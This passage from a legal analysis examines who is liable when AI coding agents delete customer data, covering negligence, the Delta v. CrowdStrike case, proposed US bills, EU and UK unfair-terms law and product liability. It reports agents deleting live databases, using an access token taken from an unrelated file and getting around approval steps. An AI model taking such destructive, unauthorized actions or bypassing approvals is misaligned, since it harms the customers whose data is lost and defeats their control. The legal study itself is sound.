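Evidence that the provider knew about earlier deletions would matter most. A provider that has received dozens of similar reports can't say the next deletion was unforeseeable, though a first one might surprise a careful company. The customer would also need to identify a precaution that the provider left out but could easily have added, such as a confirmation step before any command that removes a live database.

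The formula for ordinary negligence, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss, roughly illustrates how ordinary negligence differs from gross negligence. Suppose a confirmation step costs $50,000 a year. If it would prevent $60,000 in expected losses, skipping it is slightly careless. If it would prevent $5 million, and customers have been reporting deletions for months, skipping it starts to look like an extreme departure from ordinary care. Courts don't calculate gross negligence this way, but a jury would probably see a difference between the two cases.

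A vendor can usually defeat the claim with evidence of some real care. One that tests its agent, offers approvals and warns users about turning them off has shown more than scant care, even if its product still fails. The customer's case is strongest when approvals were on, the agent got around them, and the vendor knew about that fault but neither fixed it nor warned anyone. Crane's report of a known bug in Cursor's Plan Mode falls short of that.

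PocketOS might have a better argument against Railway, whose 48-hour delay on deletions made through its website suggests that it understood the danger and knew how to reduce it. But overlooking another way to delete data may have been only ordinary negligence.

In American courts, a customer generally can't use repairs made after an incident, such as Railway's and Replit's, to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. This rule doesn't cover earlier incidents, and a customer can ask for the provider's internal reports about them during discovery, when the parties must hand over relevant evidence.

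Juries may also be less forgiving than the legal test implies. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy argues that jurors may see an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Monroy writes for companies that deploy such systems, so the warning applies as much to a business whose agent harms its clients as to the provider.

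### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The closest large lawsuit concerns a faulty update to Falcon, software made by the security company CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024, the update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, Delta said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October, claiming more than $500 million in losses.

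CrowdStrike relied on its contract with Delta, which limits liability and excludes consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer said the contract would limit any award to "single-digit millions", which is less than 2% of the losses Delta claims.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass proceed. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". On the trespass claim, Delta said that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates and that CrowdStrike had therefore entered its computers without permission.

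Reports differ on whether Delta's fraud claim survived. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* describes it as dismissed, but The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could still pursue a narrower fraud claim about a promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door". Both accounts can be true if the judge dismissed only the part about statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022.

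The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Georgia courts dismiss a claim this early only if they are certain it can't succeed. A court can apply the economic loss rule, which keeps many purely financial losses out of tort law, to some claims and still refuse to apply a cap to gross negligence. Transportation Today therefore seems to go too far in reading the judge's rejection of Delta's arguments against the rule as a sign that the cap would hold. Liu's opinion cites a Georgia decision that a clause limiting liability for negligence doesn't limit it for willful and wanton conduct. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a disclosure made to investors after August 2025, described discovery as ongoing.

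A faulty update resembles an agent's deletion in some ways. In both cases, the customer has given a vendor's software extensive access to its systems, and the software causes damage before anyone can intervene. The vendor designs the product and can test it before release, while the customer sees little of how it works.

An agent's failure is harder to trace to a careless decision than CrowdStrike's was. CrowdStrike sent the same faulty file to everyone, and Delta could name the test that would have caught it. An agent may complete a task safely a thousand times and delete a database the next time, partly because of what it finds on the customer's computer. A single test would not reveal that risk, so the customer would have to show that the vendor tested too little or ignored the results.

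The trespass claim is also hard to apply to agents. Delta said it had refused the update, whereas PocketOS installed Cursor and set it to work. PocketOS could argue that it never gave the agent permission to use a token from an unrelated file. But it would also have to show that Anysphere knew the access was unauthorized, and nobody there knew about the command when the agent ran it.

Delta can also afford years of litigation over a $500 million claim. Agents mostly cause losses to one customer at a time, and few of those customers could pay for such a case.

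### Bills against contractual waivers

Congress could make many of these arguments unnecessary by passing the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley. The bill would make AI developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Covered harm includes property damage and financial injury. Section 201 would prohibit terms that waive a right, forbid "any forum or procedure", or unreasonably limit liability for such harm, and courts could not enforce them.

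If the bill became law, the $1,200 cap on a $50,000 loss would clearly be open to challenge. The bill counts anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, as a "deployer", and section 201 covers both negotiated contracts with deployers and standard terms. But the word "unreasonably" would allow some caps. A court might accept a cap of twelve months' fees in a contract between two large companies but reject a $100 cap for a consumer.

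Another problem is that Section 201 seems aimed at arbitration clauses and class waivers but doesn't name them. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court required a clear sign from Congress before reading another statute as overriding the Arbitration Act, so providers would have an argument for keeping their clauses. Section 201 also doesn't mention indemnities. A separate section lets a deployer who has to pay for harm the developer caused seek the money from the developer. Neither section specifies whether a developer's terms can make users pay the developer's losses, though a customer could argue that such a term limits the developer's liability.

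PocketOS might not be able to sue under the bill. The bill defines claimants to include companies, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A company could still try to use section 201 in a state-law suit, because that section also protects state-law claims.

Supporters can point out that new liability rules do little for customers who must waive them to get the product. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that the makers of an agent should be held responsible for the damage it causes if they built it recklessly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing tort law was flexible enough to cover AI, but also urged them to adopt strict liability for developers. Several Republican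 senators stressed competition with China and the need to keep innovating.

The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this raises concerns about due process and fairness. A provider that set its prices assuming its caps were valid could face claims it had no chance to price in. A ban could also raise prices for careful customers, who would help pay for the losses of those without backups. Congress could meet the objection about past harm by applying the law only to future harm. The objection about higher prices has less force against a bill that still allows reasonable limits, especially if courts reduce an award when the customer was also careless.

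BillTrack50's *US S2937* lists the bill as in committee since 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. It will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would also make waivers and unreasonable limits unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) targets contracts that force others to indemnify developers, an issue the AI LEAD Act leaves unclear. But the model bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help a company that lost one database.

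Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a narrower bill that would make developers and operators liable when agents hack into systems. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing AI bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Without a provision like section 201, a liability bill might leave customers no better protected than they are now, because providers could exclude the new liability in their terms.

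## Unfair-terms law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Statutes in the European Union and the United Kingdom test standard terms for fairness, whereas in the United States a disclaimer usually stands unless the customer finds a reason to set it aside. The tests are strictest when the customer is a consumer, meaning someone acting outside their trade or profession. Businesses get less protection, and a clause choosing American law can often remove that protection.

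### The Unfair Contract Terms Directive

The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers every term in a consumer contract that the parties did not individually negotiate. That includes nearly everything a user accepts by clicking a button. Under Article 3(1), a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally continues.

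In *Aziz v. Catalunyacaixa* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the EU's Court of Justice explained both parts of the test. A court measures the imbalance by comparing the consumer's position under the term with the position national law would give the consumer without it. It judges good faith by asking whether a seller dealing fairly could reasonably have expected the consumer to agree to the term in an individual negotiation.

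If an agent destroys data worth €3,000 and national law would otherwise award the full amount, a €100 cap on damages costs the consumer €2,900. The provider could argue that a consumer would accept the cap in return for a cheap subscription, since backups cost little. That argument is reasonable for excluding losses that a backup would have prevented, but weaker for a cap that applies however careless the provider was.

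A very low cap is also risky for the provider. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the Court of Justice held that national courts cannot rewrite an unfair term to make it fair. A court that rejected the €100 cap could not substitute €1,000, so the provider would owe whatever damages national law provides for. National courts must also consider a term's fairness on their own initiative once they have the necessary facts, which helps consumers who sue without a lawyer.

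### The Digital Content Directive

The Digital Content Directive of 2019 sets the quality that consumers can expect of digital content and of any service that lets them create, process, store or access digital data. Because it covers both, it largely avoids the American dispute over whether software is a good or a service. It also covers some free services, if the company uses the consumer's personal data for more than providing the service and meeting legal duties.

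An agent must match its contract and be fit for the purposes people normally use such products for. It must also have the functionality and security a consumer can reasonably expect, and public statements count toward those expectations. If a vendor advertised that its agent asks before deleting files, a consumer could rely on the advertisement even if the contract didn't mention it.

A provider can offer less than the required standard only if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract. Anthropic's European terms, like its US terms, warn that Actions may not "operate as you intended". Users accept that warning together with the rest of the terms, so it probably doesn't meet the requirement for separate acceptance. If a fault appears during a continuing subscription, the provider generally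 has to prove that the service was up to standard, which matters when the consumer can't inspect the model.

The consumer can require the provider to fix the service and, if that fails, can get a price reduction or end the contract. No term can remove these rights, but fixing the agent does not restore photographs it deleted. The Directive leaves compensation for such losses to national law, so the consumer still needs the liability cap to fail the fairness test.

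### The UK's Consumer Rights Act

The UK kept its consumer law when it left the EU. Part 2 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* contains essentially the same fairness test, in section 62, and extends it to negotiated terms. According to the *Technical note* (2026) from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, courts still interpret the Act in line with EU rulings made by the end of 2020. The Supreme Court and some appeal courts can depart from those rulings.

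Digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, which can include safety, and must match its description. Under section 47, a term that excludes or restricts liability for breaching these requirements does not bind the consumer, even if the term is a reasonable cap. The consumer therefore doesn't need to rely on the fairness test for these claims.

Section 39 may extend these promises to the commands an agent runs. It covers contracts in which the consumer first receives a program and then uses a "processing facility" that takes in the consumer's data and sends data back. The quality rules apply to everything the facility sends. A coding agent's installed program exchanges data with its remote model in much this way, so a command that wipes the wrong folder could be digital content of unsatisfactory quality.

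One way for providers to get around this is disclosure. The promise of satisfactory quality doesn't cover a fault that the trader specifically draws to the consumer's attention before the contract is made. This exception is easier to satisfy than the EU rule because the consumer doesn't have to accept the fault separately. A prominent warning at sign-up that the agent sometimes deletes files might be enough, but a sentence deep in the terms should not be.

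The provider could also argue that it supplies a service. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* allows one contract to fall under the rules for both digital content and services, so this argument would not necessarily remove the consumer's digital content rights. If only the service rules applied, the provider would owe reasonable care and skill. It could not exclude that duty or cap its liability below the price paid, but it could set a higher cap if that was fair.

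#### Section 46

Under section 46, a trader must repair damage or pay appropriate compensation if the consumer shows that the trader supplied digital content under a contract, that it damaged the consumer's device or other digital content, and that reasonable care and skill would have prevented damage of that kind. Unlike the quality promises, section 46 also protects people who paid nothing, provided there was a contract.

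Under the government's notes on this section of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, courts should measure care against the standards of the profession. A trader need not check every possible configuration of a consumer's device, but a trader who omits a precaution that others take is unlikely to meet the standard. A vendor whose agent deleted something outside its working folder without asking would have trouble defending itself if most rival agents asked first, and the consumer would have a harder case if none did.

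Section 46 is weaker in one respect because traders can limit their liability under it if the limit passes the fairness test, as the *Consumer Rights Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* confirm. An earlier draft of the bill prohibited any exclusion of this remedy, but the House of Lords supported amendments to allow fair ones, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported at the time. A paying customer is better off first claiming that the agent was of unsatisfactory quality, because no cap applies to that claim. A free user has only section 46 and ordinary negligence.

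The CMA's short guide for traders, *Responsibility if things go wrong* (undated), advises them to limit liability only where they are not at fault. By that standard, a cap covering the provider's own carelessness would be unfair, although the guide doesn't bind the courts. The CMA's fuller guidance, *Unfair contract terms* (2026), distinguishes exclusions that are "unlikely to be fair" from others that are "more likely to be fair", including for digital content, according to *Updated guidance on unfair contract terms*, a summary by the law firm Anthony Collins.

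The regulator can act before a consumer loses data and sues. Harbottle & Lewis' *Unfair contract terms in consumer contracts* says it can fine a company that uses unfair terms up to 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, without going to court. A large provider could therefore lose far more from a fine than from one user's claim.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI change for European consumers

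Anthropic has one set of consumer terms for the UK and another for the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland. Both took effect on 8 October 2025, the same day as its US version. An undated copy of OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* covers all of these countries.

| Clause | Anthropic, US | Anthropic, UK and EEA | OpenAI, US | OpenAI, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
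| Agent's actions | User responsible | User responsible | User responsible | User responsible |
| Quality | "As is" | "As is", apart from the user's legal rights | "As is" | Reasonable skill and care |
| Excluded losses | All damages | Unforeseeable loss and business losses | Indirect loss, including lost data | No specific exclusion of lost data |
| Cap | Six months' fees or $100 | Six months' fees or £100 (UK) or €100 (EEA) | Twelve months' fees or $100 | None |
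| Indemnity from the user | For any use | None | Only from businesses | None |
| Disputes | San Francisco courts | User's local courts available | Arbitration, with an opt-out | User's local courts |

Each cap is the greater of the two amounts. The last column describes OpenAI's terms for consumers and leaves out its extra terms for business use.

The attribution clauses hardly change in the European terms. Anthropic makes European users responsible for "all Actions", and OpenAI's European terms incorporate the service terms that make users responsible for its agents. The archived EEA terms that Anthropic used from May 2024 had no clause on Actions, and Anthropic did not raise their €100 cap on its liability when it later made users responsible for what the agent does.

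The main differences concern financial liability. In the UK version, Anthropic accepts responsibility for loss that is a foreseeable result of its breach or negligence. Lost files are a clearly foreseeable result of a faulty agent, especially when Anthropic itself warns that Actions can go wrong. The terms also cap Anthropic's liability "except as otherwise set out in this Section 10", but the cap is in section 11, and section 10 concerns ownership. If the reference should be to section 11, a user could argue that the promise to pay for foreseeable loss is one of the exceptions to the cap. Anthropic would reply that the cap would then apply to almost nothing. The Act requires courts to give an ambiguous term the reading most favorable to the consumer, so the user's argument is worth making.

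Neither European version of Anthropic's terms includes the indemnity found in its US terms, although the word still appears in the section's heading. But both versions state that subscribers may be responsible for Anthropic's losses if it ends their access over a serious breach.

OpenAI goes further and sets no cap on its liability to European consumers. Its liability clause is awkwardly worded, but in it OpenAI accepts responsibility for loss that is either foreseeable or caused by its own breach. The arbitration clause in OpenAI's US terms would have little effect on British consumers with small claims, because UK law automatically treats such clauses as unfair for claims below a set amount, which the explanatory notes give as £5,000.

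These concessions are for consumers. If someone in Europe uses OpenAI's individual service for business, an addendum restores the liability cap, California law and the exclusion of liability for lost data, and requires businesses to indemnify OpenAI. Anthropic's European consumer terms forbid commercial use and exclude liability for lost profits. It isn't clear which Anthropic document covers a self-employed British programmer who uses a personal plan for work.

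### A study of six services

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT from the position of an EU consumer. They collected 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025 and answered 59 questions about each service. Four annotators worked in six different pairs, with two people coding each service separately. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms then discussed the disagreements with each pair until they agreed on an answer.

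All six services made users responsible and liable for both inputs and outputs, and none accepted liability for either. None explained how a user could control the outputs. Pandit and colleagues argue that this is a significant imbalance, because the provider controls the model, its hidden instructions and its filters, while the user can only change the input. They also found that every provider could change its service without notice. The Directive's list of potentially unfair terms includes terms that allow changes without a valid reason. If a provider replaces the model underlying an agent, the new one may handle a risky command differently.

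The argument about control applies less clearly to agents than to chatbots, because users can often restrict an agent's permissions. A clause that makes the user responsible for setting permissions is easier to defend than one that makes the user responsible for every action the agent takes within those permissions.

The study shows how one-sided these terms are, but it doesn't establish that they are unenforceable. The researchers call most of the terms "potentially unfair" and did not examine rulings on them or differences between member states. They excluded enterprise services, and their questions concern inputs and outputs, not an agent's actions. The paper also reports an "as is" disclaimer for every service except Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's undated European terms. Those terms contain no such disclaimer and promise reasonable skill and care, though the researchers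 may have read a different version.

The clearest case is DeepSeek, whose terms applied only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lived. The researchers conclude that this is unfair under the Directive. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v. Amazon* (2016), which supports their conclusion, the Court of Justice held that a choice-of-law clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking they have lost the protection of their own country's mandatory rules.

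### A consumer whose agent wipes a home computer

Suppose a woman in Leeds has spent a year paying £20 a month for an agent under Anthropic's UK terms. She asks it to tidy her downloads folder, and it deletes all her personal files. A data recovery firm charges her £900 to get them back. Anthropic's liability cap would be £120, six months' fees.

If she persuades a court that the agent was digital content of unsatisfactory quality, she can recover the £900, because the cap doesn't apply. If she relies on section 46, she must also prove a lack of reasonable care, and the court must decide whether the cap is fair. A £120 cap would probably fail that test, because the product can delete every file a person owns. In England and Wales, she could bring either claim in the small claims track, which generally handles claims up to £10,000 and where the loser usually doesn't pay the winner's lawyers.

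Anthropic could point out that the user gave the agent access to all her files or turned off approvals. In a negligence claim, the court could reduce her damages for her share of the fault. English law generally doesn't allow that reduction for breach of a promise of quality that applies regardless of fault, though a court could still find that her own decision caused the loss.

She would get less compensation if the files were permanently lost. Family photographs have almost no market value, and English courts seldom award damages for distress over a broken contract. Although the law would remove the cap, she might still have little to claim.

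A consumer in Dublin could require Anthropic to fix the agent and seek damages under Irish law, which governs the EEA terms. The €100 cap would be subject to the Directive's fairness test, with a similar result. The consumer could also bring a claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which doesn't depend on the contract. William Baude, who lost his lecture notes in Chicago, might not count as a consumer in either country, because he was using the agent for work.

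### The reasonableness test for businesses in the UK

A company that buys an agent in the UK relies on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Under the Act, a business that limits its liability for negligence, or for breach of a contract on its own written standard terms, must prove that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the limit is a cap, courts consider what resources the supplier had to meet the liability and whether the supplier could have insured against it. Courts also consider the parties' bargaining power and whether the customer knew about the term or could have bought from another supplier without it.

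In *St Albans v. International Computers* (1996), International Computers (ICL) had sold a local council software to administer a new tax. An error overstated the number of taxpayers by 2,966, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable because ICL had £50 million of insurance and could not justify the figure it had chosen, and because the council had few other suppliers to turn to. The Court of Appeal agreed but reduced the damages because the council had recovered part of its loss from taxpayers the following year.

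In *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced contract terms that excluded indirect loss and capped damages at the price. Watford, a mail-order computer retailer, had paid £104,596 for a system that never worked properly, and it claimed £5.5 million. The court upheld both terms because two experienced businesses of similar bargaining strength had negotiated the deal. Watford had won a discount and other concessions, and it used similar exclusions with its own customers.

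| Case | Cap | Loss | Cap as share of loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *St Albans* | £100,000 | £1.3 million | About 8% | Unreasonable |
| *Watford* | £104,596 | £5.5 million (claimed) | About 2% | Reasonable |

The cap that was upheld covered a smaller share of the loss than the one that was struck down. The outcomes differed mainly because of how the parties had agreed on the figure and who could better bear or insure the risk.

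### German control of standard terms between businesses

German law gives businesses stronger protection. Section 307 of the German Civil Code invalidates standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other party, contrary to good faith, even if that party is a company. In consumer contracts, Section 309 prohibits terms that exclude or limit liability for gross negligence. It doesn't apply directly to contracts between businesses, but the courts treat it as a strong indication of what is unreasonable in them. In a 2007 ruling on a vehicle sale, the Federal Court of Justice struck down a broad exclusion between two businesses partly because it covered gross fault.

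Even for ordinary negligence, a supplier can't use standard terms to exclude liability for breaching its essential duties, which are those that make the contract worth having. It can usually limit damages for such a breach to the foreseeable loss typical of that kind of contract, but no lower. For an agent that edits databases, a court could well treat leaving unrelated data intact as an essential duty, and the cost of restoring a database as typical loss.

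As under the EU Directive, German courts don't narrow an invalid term to make it lawful. Anthropic's published liability cap for business customers has no exception for gross negligence. If German law governed the contract, the whole cap would probably be invalid, even when a customer could prove only ordinary negligence. A supplier can avoid these rules by negotiating the term, but German courts require it to be seriously willing to change the wording, and a click-through agreement would clearly not meet that requirement.

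### A small firm that loses its database

A British company in PocketOS's position would not be a consumer, so it would first have to establish which country's law applied. Anysphere's terms choose Texas law, and businesses are mostly free to make that choice. The 1977 Act overrides a foreign choice of law only if one party imposed it wholly or mainly to avoid the Act. A company that uses American law for customers everywhere can easily argue that it had another reason. A German firm would have a similar problem, since German courts generally accept a choice of foreign law in a genuinely international contract. Many small European firms therefore have the rights described above only if their provider's contract uses local law.

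The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, may give businesses some protection. It invalidates certain terms about data that one business imposes on another, including limits on liability for gross negligence. But its liability rules cover breaches of "data related obligations", and a vendor would dispute that its agent committed such a breach by deleting a database on someone else's servers.

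If English law did apply, Anysphere would have to prove that its terms were reasonable. PocketOS had no chance to negotiate the standard terms and could point out that rival vendors use similar caps, much as in *St Albans*. Anysphere could answer that it charges a modest fee and can't know how valuable each customer's data is, and that PocketOS could have kept another copy cheaply. An English court would probably accept a cap of twelve months' fees between businesses. The exclusion of liability for all lost data looks more vulnerable, because it leaves the customer with almost nothing to claim for one of a coding agent's most predictable failures.

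The 1977 Act would also generally not test PocketOS's promise to indemnify Anysphere against outsiders' claims. But PocketOS's own terms with any consumers would have to pass the stricter fairness test, and it could not escape responsibility by blaming the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. A small firm with consumer customers could therefore owe them full compensation and recover only a few months' fees from its vendor.

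## Product liability for agents and whether lost data counts as damage

Most of the claims considered so far depend on a contract or on proof that a provider was careless. Under product liability, a manufacturer owes compensation for harm caused by a defective product, even if the injured person has no contract with it. PocketOS, which may have had no contract with Anthropic, could in principle sue Anthropic on this basis.

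A disclaimer may also fail to block a product liability claim. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) gives disclaimers no effect against claims for harm to people. It doesn't extend that rule to property damage, and courts often let businesses disclaim liability to each other for such damage. New European Union rules also override disclaimers for some destroyed data. Under either system, the claimant must show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, and that the law compensates for lost data.

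### Whether an agent is a product in the United States

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, or something else, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a similar way. Software has never clearly fit this definition. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product. A command that an agent runs is closer to a tool malfunctioning, while a chatbot's bad advice resembles the encyclopedia.

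The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot app. She sued the app's maker and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the maker argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let the design defect claim proceed. Her order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

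That distinction helps the victims of destructive actions. A customer who loses a database complains about a missing confirmation step or a failed guardrail, not about any idea the agent expressed. When software runs a destructive command automatically, the damage happens without anyone having to read the command or be persuaded by it. That gives the customer a reply if the provider argues that the command was text generated by a model.

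Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker (discussed in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*). Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its language models into the app. PocketOS could try the same theory against Anthropic, whose model ran inside Cursor, but would have to show that the model itself was defective or that Anthropic took a substantial part in integrating it.

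*Garcia* is a weak precedent. Conway had to assume that the allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested her reasoning. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) gives the ruling more weight, presenting it as an extension of litigation over social media addiction, in which a federal judge also examined how the platforms' features worked. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* likewise describes courts as increasingly open to product claims against social media platforms, ride-hailing apps and chatbots.

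Other courts have disagreed. In 2023, a Los Angeles judge hearing similar social media cases dismissed the product liability claims and let a negligence claim continue. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a formula for estimating the risk of releasing criminal defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The case for treating a coding agent as a product is stronger, since companies sell it commercially and it acts directly on other systems, but the question remains open in most states.

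*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes applying product liability only when an AI system works as a bounded tool. If the harm came from extended planning by the user and the system together, courts would examine how the two had divided the work and hold the developer liable when the arrangement resembled hiring an independent contractor. The boundary would be hard to draw for coding agents. An agent that updates page numbers seems to be working as a tool, but one that searches unrelated files for a token and uses it on a hosting company's server has done some planning of its own.

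### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and lists software as a product. According to its preamble, this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. An agent that runs commands clearly qualifies as a product, but the content of digital files, such as e-books, and "mere source code" do not.

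A company that sells an agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. For a private user of Cursor, Anysphere would be the manufacturer of the product and Anthropic the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in Anthropic's model made the agent defective, the user could claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide it. Because both companies are outside the EU, the user could also claim against an importer or authorised representative there, if there is one.

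The Directive covers products in general. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

### What counts as a defect in a system that errs at random

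American law recognises three kinds of product defect, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets them out for AI agents. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the normal production process that makes one item more dangerous than the rest. A design defect affects every item, because the maker chose a feature whose risks exceed its benefits. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings.

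If an agent handles 10,000 tasks safely and wipes a database on the next, a court would probably examine the agent's design, even though such a rare failure resembles a manufacturing defect. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, but that kind of defect makes one unit different from the rest, like a cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. The agent that wiped the database is the same program and the same model that completed the other tasks. Providers usually build some randomness into a model's output, so an occasional bad output is part of how the product normally works.

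Design defect claims are harder to win. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how supposedly strict liability for design defects has drifted towards negligence, because the claimant must usually show that the maker could have chosen a reasonable alternative design. The paper argues that courts could instead apply truly strict liability to AI systems, as they do to manufacturing defects.

#### Consumer expectations

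Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. California accepts this test as an alternative to weighing risks against benefits, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) its Supreme Court limited the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience.

William Baude's case would suit the consumer expectations test, because jurors don't need an expert to know what people expect of an assistant asked to renumber pages. PocketOS's case involves access tokens, a hosting company's server and a staging environment, so a California court would probably want expert evidence and a comparison of risks and benefits. The provider would also argue that consumers know AI makes mistakes. Consumers do expect some wrong answers, but far fewer would expect the AI to delete their files.

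#### Risk against utility

Courts in most states compare a design's risks with its benefits and consider whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Texas requires the claimant to prove that the alternative was feasible and would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

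*Operational Agency* (2026) connects this test to Learned Hand's negligence formula and includes human oversight among the precautions whose burden a court would weigh. An agent that asks before acting is an obvious alternative design, but its value depends largely on when it asks.

Suppose an agent performs 20 million tasks a year with 50 commands each. One task in 100,000 ends in a harmful deletion that costs $5,000 on average, so the annual loss is $1 million. Each approval request takes 10 seconds of a user's time, worth about 17 cents at $60 an hour. One task in 200 includes a single irreversible deletion, and asking before those deletions would prevent 80% of the harm.

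| Design | Requests a year | Cost of users' time | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every command | 1 billion | About $167 million | At most $1 million |
| Ask before irreversible deletions | 100,000 | About $17,000 | $800,000 |

A design that asks before every command fails the test badly, and it would also teach users to approve without reading. A design that asks only before irreversible deletions passes easily, even if engineers cost another $100,000 and half the users approve without reading. The figures are invented, but large changes in them wouldn't change either result. The test can still be applied when an agent behaves randomly, because it compares how often each design fails across all its uses and doesn't require anyone to explain a particular run.

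The agent's records could help the claimant. *Operational Agency* argues that a system's internal risk assessments could supply the probabilities that Hand's formula needs. If an agent's log showed that the model had flagged the command as irreversible before the deletion, the vendor would struggle to argue that its software couldn't have paused before running it. *Acting with AI* would go further and treat poor or selectively kept logs as evidence of a design defect.

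A vendor whose agent can ask for approval before running commands has a good defence if the customer turned that feature off. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a school bus reversed into an employee of a bus company that had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm. New York's highest court held that the bus was not defective without the alarm, because the buyer knew about the option and was well placed to judge the risk. An experienced programmer who switches on automatic execution is in much the same position as the bus company, but a lecturer using the default settings is not. The defence also fails if the agent ran the command without approval while the feature was on.

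Alexey Grigorev would have trouble with any design claim because his agent announced the destroy command before running it, which is roughly what the safer design would have done. He could argue that a better design would have listed what the command would remove.

#### The European test

Under Article 7 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by the expectations of the public at large, not those of the particular user. They consider the product's presentation, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and its likely effect in combination with other products, which for an agent would include cloud storage and hosting services. The claimant doesn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, but the existence of a better product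 doesn't by itself prove a defect.

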